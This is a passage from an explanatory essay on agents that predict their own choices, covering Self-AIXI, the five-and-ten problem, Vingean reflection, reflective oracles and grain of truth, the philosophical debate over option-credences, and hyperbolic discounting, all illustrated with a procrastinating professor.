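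The professor example shows why a condition like this is necessary. Suppose he gets an invitation every week and considers just two hypotheses about himself. On both, he declines every invitation. On the "diligent" hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.4, he would write the review if he ever accepted, and on the "lazy" hypothesis he wouldn't. Accepting is worth 10 to him if he writes the review and 0 if he doesn't, so he values accepting at 4 and declines. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights stay the same, and he declines again the next week. If he did accept, he would choose between 10 and 0 when the time came, and he would write the review. The diligent hypothesis is therefore true, but he never finds out because he never accepts. He can be stuck with a false and unflattering belief about himself even though one of his hypotheses is true and he reasons correctly from his evidence.

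Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, credit Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, with noticing that the original proof makes unjustified assumptions. They remove the third condition by having Self-AIXI occasionally choose at random. If the professor chooses at random one time in ten, he will accept about one invitation in twenty. The first time he does, he will very probably write the review. That raises the weight of the diligent hypothesis from 0.4 to about 0.93 and the value of accepting from 4.1 to 8.8. But an agent that keeps choosing at random, like the agent on the cliff, can only get close to the best performance.

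Catt and colleagues also compared a version of Self-AIXI that a computer can run with a similar version of AIXI. Self-AIXI did better in three simple environments and equally well in two others. At least in such cases, an agent can avoid a lot of planning by learning what it tends to do.

### The five-and-ten problem

Self-AIXI models itself, but still as something separate from its environment. It keeps its weights for policies separate from its weights for environments, so what it learns about its own behavior does not change its beliefs about the environment. If it met an exact copy of itself, observing its own choices would not improve its predictions of the copy.

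An embedded agent, like any real machine, is part of the world it reasons about. It can't hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to contain the agent, including the model itself. It also has to make predictions that may affect its own actions, and so whether the predictions come true. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong even in a very easy choice.

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let A be the bill it takes and U the amount it gets, so U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent is a computer program that knows these rules and its own code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. If the search ends without one, it takes the ten.

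This seemingly sensible design can have a problem with the statement S: "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the five. So A = 5.
3. By the rules, U = 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The second half begins "if A = 10". But A is not 10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So the second half is true as well.
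5. It follows that if there is a proof of S, then S is true. The agent's logical system can go through steps 1 to 4 itself, so it can prove this.
6. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S.
7. So there is a proof of S. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent's conclusion, "if A = 10 then U = 0", is true, but only because the agent does not take the ten. A person who says "if I took the ten, I would get nothing" means that taking it would turn out badly, which is false here. The agent needs this second kind of "if" to choose well, but it can prove only statements of the first kind.

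One repair is to add a top-priority rule that if the agent can prove it won't take a particular bill, it takes that bill. This prevents the agent from proving S, as long as its logical system is sound. Together with the rules of the game, S implies that taking the ten would give the agent both 0 and 10 dollars, which is impossible, so a proof of S would lead to a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten. The new rule would then make the agent take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. The repair works by preventing the agent from proving in advance which bill it will take.

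An agent that uses probabilities can run into a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the five, the probability of getting ten dollars given that it takes the ten is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Self-AIXI's random choices prevent this by giving every action a nonzero probability. But if that probability is small, the estimate may still be poor. For example, if the agent expects to take the ten only when its sensors are faulty, its prediction of what happens given that it takes the ten will mostly describe what happens when its sensors are faulty.

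### Vingean reflection

Most agents with limited computing power, by contrast, can't work out what they will do later, because by then they will have learned more and thought for longer. Theorists call the problem of trusting such a later self *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that it is hard to write about characters smarter than yourself.

We can often predict how well someone will do without predicting what they will do. In the standard chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91 per cent. A spectator can expect this without foreseeing any of her moves, and if he could foresee them all, he would be as good as she is. Similarly, a professor who accepts an invitation to review a book doesn't know what his review will say, because to know that he would have to have written it already. He knows at most that he will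 read the book carefully and won't send a review he thinks is wrong.

AIXI already works out the best response to everything it might learn, so its later self's choices can't surprise it. A more realistic agent can't do this in advance, so it would need some general reason to trust its later self.

Löb's theorem also limits what a machine can prove about its own future actions. Suppose a machine takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and will follow the same rule tomorrow. To conclude today that whatever it does tomorrow will be safe, it must be able to prove, for any action, "if I prove tomorrow that this action is safe, then it is safe". But if it uses the same logical system on both days, Löb's theorem implies that it can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. So it can't trust tomorrow's proofs in advance unless it can prove the same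 things today. It could trust a later self that used a weaker system, but that later self could trust only one with a still weaker system, and so on.

People usually rely on track records instead. Kim and Lee describe an agent, AIQI, that does something similar. For each available action, it predicts the total reward it will get over the next several turns, based on what followed in similar situations in the past. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, apart from occasional random choices. It has no model of its environment and no list of policies, and it predicts how well its later actions will turn out without predicting the actions themselves.

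Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes as close to the best possible performance as one likes, provided it makes few enough random choices and looks far enough ahead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each turn counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and a shortfall of 0.1 is acceptable. According to their theorem, it is then enough for the agent to choose at random once in 10,000 turns and to predict its rewards over the next 917 turns. (The theorem gives sufficient settings, so the agent might manage with less.)

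Kim and Lee show that if AIQI learns from a history produced by another policy, it may choose actions that would work well for that policy but badly for its own. A young professor could make the same mistake by accepting reviews because doing so worked out well for his supervisor. AIQI's predictions also depend on its later choices, which in turn depend on its predictions. The proof therefore assumes that the true pattern of AIQI's future rewards is one of the hypotheses it started with.

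### One distribution for actions and percepts

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had generated them all. Joint AIXI then plans to maximize expected reward under this distribution.

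They prove that the distribution can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn and gets its choice back as its reward. For some infinite sequence of choices, the distribution never settles on the right prediction, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. This can't happen to the original AIXI, because its hypotheses include this environment, and the probability it gives to the correct rewards can never fall below that environment's starting weight.

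Wyeth and Hutter's result only covers actions picked by an adversary, and no program could compute the sequence that causes the failure. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. The failure also depends on the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. If the probabilities are scaled up to add up to 1, the distribution learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

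Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence about the world. When it takes an action that a program predicted, it gives that program more weight, including when predicting percepts. However, it updates only on its past actions and the one it is considering, not on those it intends to take later. Wyeth and Hutter call this "somewhat short-sighted". A professor who reasoned like this would treat his acceptance as evidence about the world but ignore any evidence from his intention to write the review.

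### Agents that predict one another

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine actions and percepts for a different reason. They study agents that deal with other agents. For example, an editor decides whether to send the professor another book by predicting whether he will review it. To predict her decision, the professor has to consider what she expects of him, so he needs some view of what he is likely to do. She may in turn be considering what he expects of her.

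Their embedded Bayesian agents assign weights to "universes", which are hypotheses about both the environment and the agent itself. The weighted average of these universes gives the agent a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts its next percept. Because each universe covers both the agent and the environment, evidence about one can change the agent's predictions about the other. For example, an agent that considers another agent similar to itself can learn about the other agent by observing its own behaviour.

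To find the policy with the highest value, such an agent keeps the environment model but replaces the self-model with each policy it evaluates. Unlike the professor, it doesn't forecast its later lapses in this calculation. Its actions matter because they are evidence about which universe it is in. The calculation requires every possible history to have a probability above zero, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can meet this condition by including a universe in which everything happens at random among those it considers.

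They use the prisoner's dilemma with a twin to show the difference this makes. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other player is an exact copy that will choose as it does, and that otherwise the other player will toss a coin. Before choosing, the agent gives itself an even chance of cooperating. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.9, so its expected payoff is 2.7. If it defects, that probability is 0.1 and its expected payoff is 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent like Self-AIXI, which does not treat its own choice as evidence about the other player, would put the probability that the other player cooperates at 0.5 either way. Its expected payoff is then 3 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, so it defects.

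With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the chance of facing a copy is above about 43 per cent. Causal decision theorists would reject this calculation, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows this sort of cooperation, and partly because it fits existing AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

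Their results depend on what game theorists call a *grain of truth*, meaning that each agent gives nonzero weight to the true hypothesis. If an agent does this, its predictions eventually converge on the right ones, even when the other agents are still learning. But it is hard to find a list of hypotheses that meets this condition. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and the first agent's best policy isn't on the second agent's list. Adding it to that list changes what the second agent expects, and so may change the second agent's own best policy to one that isn't on the first agent's list. Adding that policy may change the first agent's best policy, and so on. The agents need a list that already contains the best policies for agents who use it.

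*Reflective oracles* provide such a list. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers no program could compute alone. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. For example, a program can ask whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than a half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints 1, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the program always prints 1, and the answer is wrong again. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly a half and either answer is allowed.

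*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to build a class of environments that can contain other agents reasoning about the same class. It shows that agents in these environments come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, if each agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts on it. Some reflective oracles are "limit computable": a program can make a series of guesses that settle on the oracle's answers, though there may be no way to tell when they have settled. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can meet Self-AIXI's second condition, that its own policy must be among those it considers. Wyeth, Hutter and two co-authors reached a similar result at about the same time. The blog post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain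 of truth* describes their result as suggesting an embedded version of AIXI.

Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that are part of their own universes, and prove that an alternative to reflective oracles exists. They also prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are connected with those of others. These beliefs can be wrong about things the agents never try. For example, two agents could both keep defecting because each wrongly believes that cooperating would be a sign that the other will defect. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities.

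The case for self-prediction in this work rests mainly on mutual prediction. A professor who writes only for himself has no editor whose expectations he must consider, so this argument gives him no reason to predict his own choices. He may have other reasons, such as avoiding the work of planning or allowing for his unreliability in the evenings. A lone agent embedded in its environment can also need to predict something about itself, but not necessarily its choices. For example, a robot whose calculations drain its battery has to know roughly how much power it uses while thinking, whatever it then decides to do.

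## Predicting a choice while making it

Most of the predictions considered so far concern what an agent will do later. When Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation, he wants to know how he will spend his evenings in the spring. He could also ask how likely he is to accept the invitation, although he is still deciding whether to accept it. An *option-credence* is the probability an agent gives to taking an option it is still deliberating about. Several philosophers think nobody can rationally have one. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave this thesis its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

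*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) uses the example of choosing between red and white wine at dinner. In the morning, you might put your chance of having red at two thirds. A friend could still give that figure in the evening while you study the wine list, but according to the thesis, you can't give any figure until you have chosen. You can still estimate your chance of having red next Tuesday, because you aren't deciding that now. Under the thesis, the professor can therefore put his chance of writing the review at 0.2 while he decides whether to accept.

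### Bets on one's own choice

One argument for the thesis starts from a common way of measuring belief. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Suppose you slightly prefer red wine and are offered a bet that pays a dollar if you choose red. You can buy the bet and then order the red, so you gain at any price below a dollar. By this measure your credence in choosing red is 1, no matter how slight your preference is or how long you have been hesitating.

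Bets on the white wine are no more informative. Suppose red is worth two dollars more to you than white. A bet that costs $1 and pays $5 if you choose white gives you a profit of $4, so you should buy it and order the white. A bet that costs $10 and pays $14 is just as attractive, although the odds are much worse. Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that only the size of the profit matters. Your response to the bet shows how much you like each wine, not how likely you think you are to choose it.

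In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) adds that white is an option for you only if your beliefs leave open that you will choose it. If your betting rate is your credence, you are certain that you will choose red, so red is your only option. The same would happen in every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that deliberating agents have credences about what they will choose. He concedes that such credences would be coherent, but thinks they would be useless because an agent could not use them to evaluate its options.

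White gives an example of why predictions about a choice you are still making seem useless. You are lying in bed wondering whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay there. Suppose you take this as a reason to get up. If it persuades you, it is no longer true that you will probably stay in bed, so you no longer have that reason to get up.

Hájek replies that credences and betting rates can differ. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he would lie awake worrying about the bet. Betting on your own choice interferes with the choice in a similar way. He also denies that being certain you won't do something removes the option. You can be certain that you won't order a glass of petrol with your dinner and still be able to order one if it is available. Someone who is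 certain that she will choose rationally may still have to deliberate to find out which choice is rational.

These replies seem to me to defeat the argument from betting, though they don't show that option-credences are useful. Hájek gives examples of that too. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If you can't have a credence about going to Iraq, you can't have one about whether she will worry. Self-AIXI is another example, since it ignores the forecast of its present action when choosing but uses that forecast afterwards to learn about its own policy.

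Option-credences can even affect what the options are worth. In Brian Skyrms's model, an agent starts with some credence in each option and uses these credences to calculate the options' expected values. It then raises its credence in the options that look better than the average, weighted by its current credences, and repeats this until its credences settle. Suppose you and a friend get separated in a town with two cafés, and neither of you has a phone. She knows you well and will go wherever she expects you to go. If you notice that you are leaning towards the café by the station, you have more reason to go there, because she has probably predicted this.

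The philosopher James Joyce defends option-credences, but *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) reports that he considers reasoning of the form "I am likely to do it, so I should" always fallacious. Such reasoning is fallacious in White's example, but not in the café example, where your leaning is evidence about where your friend will be.

### Treating oneself as a stranger

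A second argument is based on agency. Spohn thought it absurd to assign probabilities to things you can bring about as you please. Levi similarly held that you can't treat an action as subject to your control while predicting whether you will do it. One way to explain this is that when you deliberate, you assume your reasons can move you, but when you predict your choice, you treat yourself as an object moved by outside causes.

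Hájek answers that your friend can predict which wine you will order without denying that you are a free agent. It is hard to see why you would deny your own freedom by making the same prediction. You also have better evidence than she does, since you may notice a slight inclination towards the red before anyone else could.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies that Hájek parodied the argument from agency and missed the strongest version of the thesis, which she takes from Berislav Marušić's 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. She thinks choosing a wine is too easy to show the problem. Her main example is someone thinking about running a marathon who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes she will keep up the training, she believes something against her evidence. If she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely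 resolve to do it. It seems she must be irrational, be insincere, or give up on difficult things.

Vavova compares this with a runner who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners, even though the first can decide to keep training and the second can't decide to win the lottery. If the first runner treats her record like a lottery, she is mistaken about what is up to her and may cause her own failure.

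Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but doesn't conclude that it eliminates it. Evidence of likely failure still matters, because it shows that the task is difficult. A smoker who ignores the statistics may try to quit without support and during a stressful time. Vavova suggests two ways the runner could treat her record differently from the lottery. The runner might be less confident of failing than her record alone would indicate, or she might regard the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

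Whether the runner keeps training depends mostly on later choices, which even Levi allows her to predict while she decides whether to enter. So Vavova is defending a somewhat different thesis from the one Hájek attacked. Her first suggestion also seems risky. If a professor's record supports a 0.2 chance that he will write, but he assigns 0.6 because writing is up to him, he will accept an invitation he should have declined. The runner can respect the difference between the race and the lottery without changing her estimate. She can improve her chances in the race by finding a training partner, but nothing she does will improve her chances in the lottery.

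### How much of the dispute is verbal

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that the two sides often disagree only about words. ("DARC" comes from Hájek's name for the thesis, "deliberation annihilates reflexive credences".) They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something relevant, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, but she has no new figure yet. Her old figure may still be stored, and whether she has a credence now depends on whether we call a stored figure a credence.

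Hájek objected that, according to the thesis, credences would suddenly vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. Liu and Price think that deliberation is a kind of updating, so a gap in one's credences while deliberating is no more alarming than the gap in Marple's. Anyone who needs time to think has a similar gap.

Liu and Price also propose a deeper reason for the gap, based on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look at the weather, not into your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally consider what to do. They imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is making up his mind, the second question repeats the first. If she asks what he expects to order tomorrow, he can answer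 by considering how he usually behaves.

The guest might carry a phone that predicts his breakfasts from his past orders. Liu and Price accept that the guest and his phone together have an option-credence. But the phone isn't responsible for his decision, so it isn't part of the deliberating agent, as "agent" is usually understood.

Liu and Price find the same sort of verbal difference between Joyce and Levi. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a belief about what one will do, so on his view people have such beliefs while deliberating. Levi, like the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, classifies intentions separately from beliefs. But Joyce also holds that someone deliberating may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and Liu and Price think this is really Levi's thesis in different words.

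Even if this diagnosis is right, the two sides can still dispute whether it is always legitimate to ignore this evidence. In the café example it isn't, because you would be ignoring evidence about where to find your friend. They can also dispute whether anything prevents a person from using the evidence while deliberating. The guest can surely remember, while still hesitating, that he has ordered toast on six of the last seven mornings. Liu and Price could say that he stops deliberating while he thinks about this, but that would make their thesis true mainly by definition. Vavova asks how someone should respond to evidence that she will fail at something that is up to her, and that question doesn't depend on what we call a credence.

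### Being certain and still having to decide

Hieronymi distinguishes prediction from decision less sharply. Whether you predict that you will lose a match or decide to throw it, you expect to lose. When you predict, you answer the question of whether you will lose, using evidence such as your opponent's skill, whereas when you decide, you answer the question of whether to lose, using reasons you think count in favour of losing.

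She imagines that you volunteer for an experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They promise not to make you do anything out of character, and they tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you are certain that you will go. But to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to walk, and you will do so because of something that seems to count in favour of it, such as the fresh air. Your prediction doesn't make that decision for you, so the neuroscientists still have to bring it about.

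Many philosophers have inferred from such cases that you can't make a decision while certain of its outcome, or must at least put the certainty out of your mind. Hieronymi disagrees. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement. You can say "Yes, I know I will" and still have the decision to make, because you don't yet see the reasons for adopting as clearly as you expect to. As they become clearer, you may well become more confident that she was right.

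Hieronymi accepts that you must regard the future as open to make a decision about it, but only in the sense that you must believe the outcome depends on your decision. She contrasts the adoption, which is certain but depends on what you decide, with a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever you do. The fatal outcome is uncertain, but you can only plan around it, because you can't sensibly decide to avoid it.

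This is a good reply to Levi's claim that an option must be something that, as far as you know, you might take. It doesn't show that predicting a decision gives you a reason to make it, and Hieronymi doesn't claim that it does in the adoption case. But a prediction can sometimes give you such a reason. If you expect the neuroscientists to make you walk in an hour, you might decide to go now because you would rather not wait.

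### Beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman linked prediction and decision more closely than Hieronymi does. On his view, to intend to do something is to have a certain kind of self-fulfilling belief that you will do it. Joyce adopted this idea. In his version, as Liu and Price describe it, an agent's confidence that she will decide on an action rises or falls during deliberation with how desirable the action seems, and she has decided once she becomes certain.

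Joyce acknowledges that this looks irrational, because the agent changes her beliefs about what she will do without learning anything about it. He answers that adopting either belief gives her evidence for it. If being sure that she will go for a run would make her go, and being sure that she won't would keep her at home, she will be right either way. Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom".

However, if either belief would be correct, you can't use evidence to decide which one to adopt. Joyce says you decide by how desirable the action is. Believing something because you want it to be true is usually wishful thinking, but it is harmless here because the belief makes itself true. Still, your reasons for running lead you to adopt one belief and not the other, and Hieronymi says you use these reasons to answer the question of whether to run. So Velleman's theory still seems to need a practical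 question alongside the predictive one, even if a single state of mind answers both.

A simple model shows how several expectations can each be correct. Suppose a man expects with probability q that he will go for a run before work. He wavers three times between his alarm and the front door. Each time, independently, the inclination to go wins with probability q, because expecting to go encourages him. He goes if it wins at least twice. The chance that it wins all three times is q³ and the chance that it wins exactly twice is 3q²(1 − q), so his actual chance of going is

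q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

His expectation is self-confirming if this equals q. Rearranging gives q(2q − 1)(q − 1) = 0, so the self-confirming expectations are 0, 0.5 and 1.

Now suppose he finds out his true chance each week and adopts it as his new expectation. If he starts at 0.6, his expectation goes to 0.65, then 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. If he starts at 0.4, it goes to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. An expectation of exactly 0.5 would stay there, but a small error on either side grows by about half each week, because the slope of 3q² − 2q³ is 6q − 6q², which is 1.5 at q = 0.5. Only 0 and 1 are stable, because the slope there is zero and small errors shrink almost to nothing.

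A man who starts with an expectation of 0.4 and keeps correcting it accurately therefore ends up never running, although he could have become a reliable runner if he had started with a slightly higher expectation. His evidence is never misleading, but it only shows what follows from the expectation he already has. If he can adopt a higher expectation because he has good reason to run, he should.

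This freedom depends on expectations strongly affecting what the agent does. Suppose Professor Procrastinate's chance of writing a review is 0.1 + 0.3q, where q is his confidence that he will write it, so that complete confidence would raise the chance only from 0.1 to 0.4. His only self-confirming expectation is then 1/7, or about 0.14, and evidence settles what he should expect. Joyce similarly allows epistemic freedom only for actions that the agent is currently deliberating about and takes to depend entirely on what she now decides. The professor can't become diligent next spring just by believing on Monday that he will be.

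Some agents may have no self-confirming expectation. A contrary man might go running if he thinks the probability that he will go is below 0.5, and stay at home otherwise. His actual chance of going is then always 0 or 1, and never matches his expectation. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a blog post, suggests more generally that complete information about a free agent and her situation may not always be enough to predict her action, even if she doesn't choose at random. The contrary man is a limited example of this, since an observer who doesn't tell him the prediction can easily predict what he will do.

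### How far to plan around one's failings

If the professor can't remove his failing by believing something better of himself, he has to decide how far his plans should allow for it. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept the invitation, because accepting is part of the best course he could follow. *Actualists* think he ought to decline, because what he ought to do depends on what he would actually do afterwards. White lists Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter among the actualists, and Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman among the possibilists. Holly Goldman is on both lists, for an actualist paper in 1976 and a possibilist one in 1978.

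Possibilists seem to give bad advice to someone who won't follow all of it. If Stella, the doctor with two injections, gives only the first, her patient will be worse off than if she had given neither. Actualists seem to let people off too easily. White quotes the philosopher David Enoch's example of someone who is told that he ought to save a drowning child and answers, "but I'm not gonna," which doesn't excuse him from saving the child.

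The main intermediate view is Douglas Portmore's, which philosophers call *securitism*. On this view, what a person ought to do at a given time depends on what she can ensure through the intentions and other attitudes she has at that time. Suppose one professor would write the review if he firmly resolved to do so now, but he has no intention of doing this. Another would abandon the review in the spring however firmly he resolved now. The three views give them different advice:

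| | Would write if he resolved to now | Would not write even if he resolved to now |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept and write | Accept and write |
| Actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Accept and write | Decline |

The intermediate view seems right about both professors. The first could solve the problem immediately, so his present unwillingness shouldn't excuse him. The second can't settle now what he will do in the spring, and if he accepts, his friend will probably suffer. White similarly finds it plausible that what you have most reason to do now doesn't depend on what you are willing to do now, but he thinks it can depend on what you will be willing to do later.

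Marušić would object that the second professor is engaging in "epistemic evasion", his term for using evidence to settle a question that you ought to settle by deciding. He thinks that people who do this treat something that is up to them as if it were not. White replies that the professor only has to admit that he can't settle the matter on Monday, and that he can still accept that he will choose freely in the spring and will be to blame if he chooses badly.

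White does think that some people use their predictions evasively. His examples include Pierre, who betrays a friend's secret now because he will probably let it out one day anyway. To explain what goes wrong, White compares three courses of action: the best (A), the second-best (B), and starting A without finishing it (C). If a reason for preferring B to C is also a reason for preferring B to A, it can't help to justify B. The reasons for A already outweigh it, and a more reliable agent would have to set it aside. White calls this the *anti-opportunism constraint*.

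For example, suppose another journal will pay the professor a fee for work he can do only if he declines his friend's invitation. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 as before, but 3 of the 5 points for declining come from the fee. If his chance of writing is 0.3, accepting is worth 3, so a simple comparison of expected values favours declining. Under White's constraint the fee doesn't count, because a reliable professor would have given it up to write the review. Declining is then worth only 2, and the professor should accept. If his chance of writing were 0.1, accepting would be worth 1 and he could justifiably decline for his friend's sake, even though he would also get the fee.

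The constraint applies whether or not the motive is selfish. White thinks Pierre would still be wrong to tell the secret in order to cheer up someone else. But if Pierre expects that he will otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm, he may be justified in telling it now. His reason would be to protect his friend's reputation, which is also a reason for the best course, keeping the secret, so it has not been outweighed by the reasons for that course.

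Hieronymi agrees with White about these cases but explains them a little differently. White objects to Pierre's attitude, which treats a flaw in his character as an opportunity, while Hieronymi objects to the reasons he acts on, because even now he thinks they would be bad reasons for telling the secret later. She also thinks even a responsible plan of this kind is unfortunate in a way, because the professor who declines has to treat his decision in the spring as though somebody else were going to make it. She regards this as ordinary weakness of will, not an attempt to escape responsibility.

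A consequentialist will probably reject White's constraint. White accepts that the constraint would rule nothing out if all reasons came from a single value, such as the greatest total happiness. Following it can also leave someone worse off, as when a dieter passes up the pizza even though he will abandon his diet whatever he does today.

White is less sure what to say about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably start again and would then save $10. She could keep the pack and still give up for good, so the anti-opportunism constraint doesn't rule out keeping it. White considers a further principle that would give less weight to the cost of failing when an act, like throwing the cigarettes away, makes success more likely. He also points out that expected value may explain the case on its own. If throwing the pack away raises her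 chance of quitting by one percentage point, and quitting is worth $5,000 to her, she gains $50 on average and risks only $10.

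## How an agent keeps to a plan under temptation

Patty expects that one day she will want to smoke more than she wants to abstain, although she will have learned nothing new about either option. Such a shift is called *time inconsistency*, a change in the ranking of the same options merely because time has passed. Professor Procrastinate's preference for television over writing on a Friday evening is another example.

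The economist Robert Strotz analysed the problem in the mid-1950s. Economists now call an agent *naive* if he doesn't foresee that his preferences will change, so he makes whatever plan looks best today and expects to follow it. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change. He can choose only plans he will still want to carry out when the time comes, or he can use *precommitment*, arranging matters in advance so that the later impulse can't win or doesn't arise. Ulysses precommits when he has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens.

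### How delay changes a ranking

In experiments with people and other animals, the value of a reward falls quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A hyperbola describes the fall fairly well:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the value the reward would have immediately, D is the delay, and k measures impatience.

Suppose k is 1 per day and the professor has a free evening every ten days. Watching television is worth 40 to him on the evening. Writing gives him nothing that evening, but two days later he sends the pages to his editor, and her thanks are worth 100. Ten days before the evening, television is worth 40/11, or 3.6, and writing is worth 100/13, or 7.7, so he plans to write. When the evening comes, television is worth 40 and writing only 100/3, or 33.3. He sincerely prefers to write until eight hours before the evening begins, when his preference changes.

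An exponential discounter never changes his mind like this. He multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, so ten extra days shrink the values of television and writing in the same proportion and can't reverse their order. If the factor is 0.6, he prefers television both on the evening (40 to 36) and ten days earlier (0.24 to 0.22). If it is 0.8, he prefers writing at both times.

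A naive professor makes his plan and takes no precautions, while a sophisticated one would give up as much as 4.1 in present value, ten days ahead, to have someone take the television away. But foresight can harm an agent who cannot precommit. In 1999 the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed that sophisticated agents sometimes give in sooner than naive ones. For example, the professor might have a ripening cheese that is worth 30 if he eats it today, 55 tomorrow and 100 the day after. If he is naive, he waits today because he expects to eat the ripe cheese, which is worth 33.3 to him now. Tomorrow he eats it, because 55 is more than 100/2, the value to him then of waiting another day. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would eat it tomorrow, which is worth only 27.5 to him today, so he eats it at once for 30.

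Some psychologists and economists explain impulsive choices by arousal instead. Sexually aroused people, for example, become more inclined to take a smaller sum now rather than a larger one later. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who has done much to develop the hyperbolic theory, accepts that arousal matters but doubts that it explains everything, since people also put off dull paperwork, and some prefer the earlier of two payments even when both are months away.

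The evidence for hyperbolic discounting in adults is mixed. When researchers looked at individuals' financial choices, exponential curves fitted about half of the subjects better than hyperbolic ones. Ainslie thinks these people discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned to compensate. He may be right, but his explanation makes the theory hard to test on adults, because both consistent and inconsistent choices would fit it.

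### Deciding for a whole series

Ainslie's theory also suggests how a person might resist without anyone's help. Suppose that on his free evening the professor thinks about this evening and the next three together. Discounting everything to the present, he gets these values:

| Plan | This evening | Three later evenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write | 33.3 | 15.1 | 48.4 |
| Always watch television | 40.0 | 6.8 | 46.8 |
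| Watch television now, write afterwards | 40.0 | 15.1 | 55.1 |

If he must make the same choice every evening, he prefers to write, although he would prefer television if this were the only evening. The later evenings are far enough away that he still ranks writing above television for them, as he does when he plans, and together they outweigh his preference for television tonight. With only three evenings in total, he would still narrowly prefer television, since always writing would be worth 45.4 and always watching television 45.5.

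Bundling choices like this doesn't change which option an exponential discounter prefers. Each later evening offers the same two options with both values reduced in the same proportion, so the agent prefers the same option for the series as for a single evening. With a discount factor of 0.6 per day, four evenings of television are worth 40.2 and four of writing are worth 36.2.

But in the last row of the table, the professor's best plan is to watch television this evening and write on the others, and he can make the same plan again on his next free evening. To resist, he needs some reason to think that he can't watch television this evening and still write on the others.

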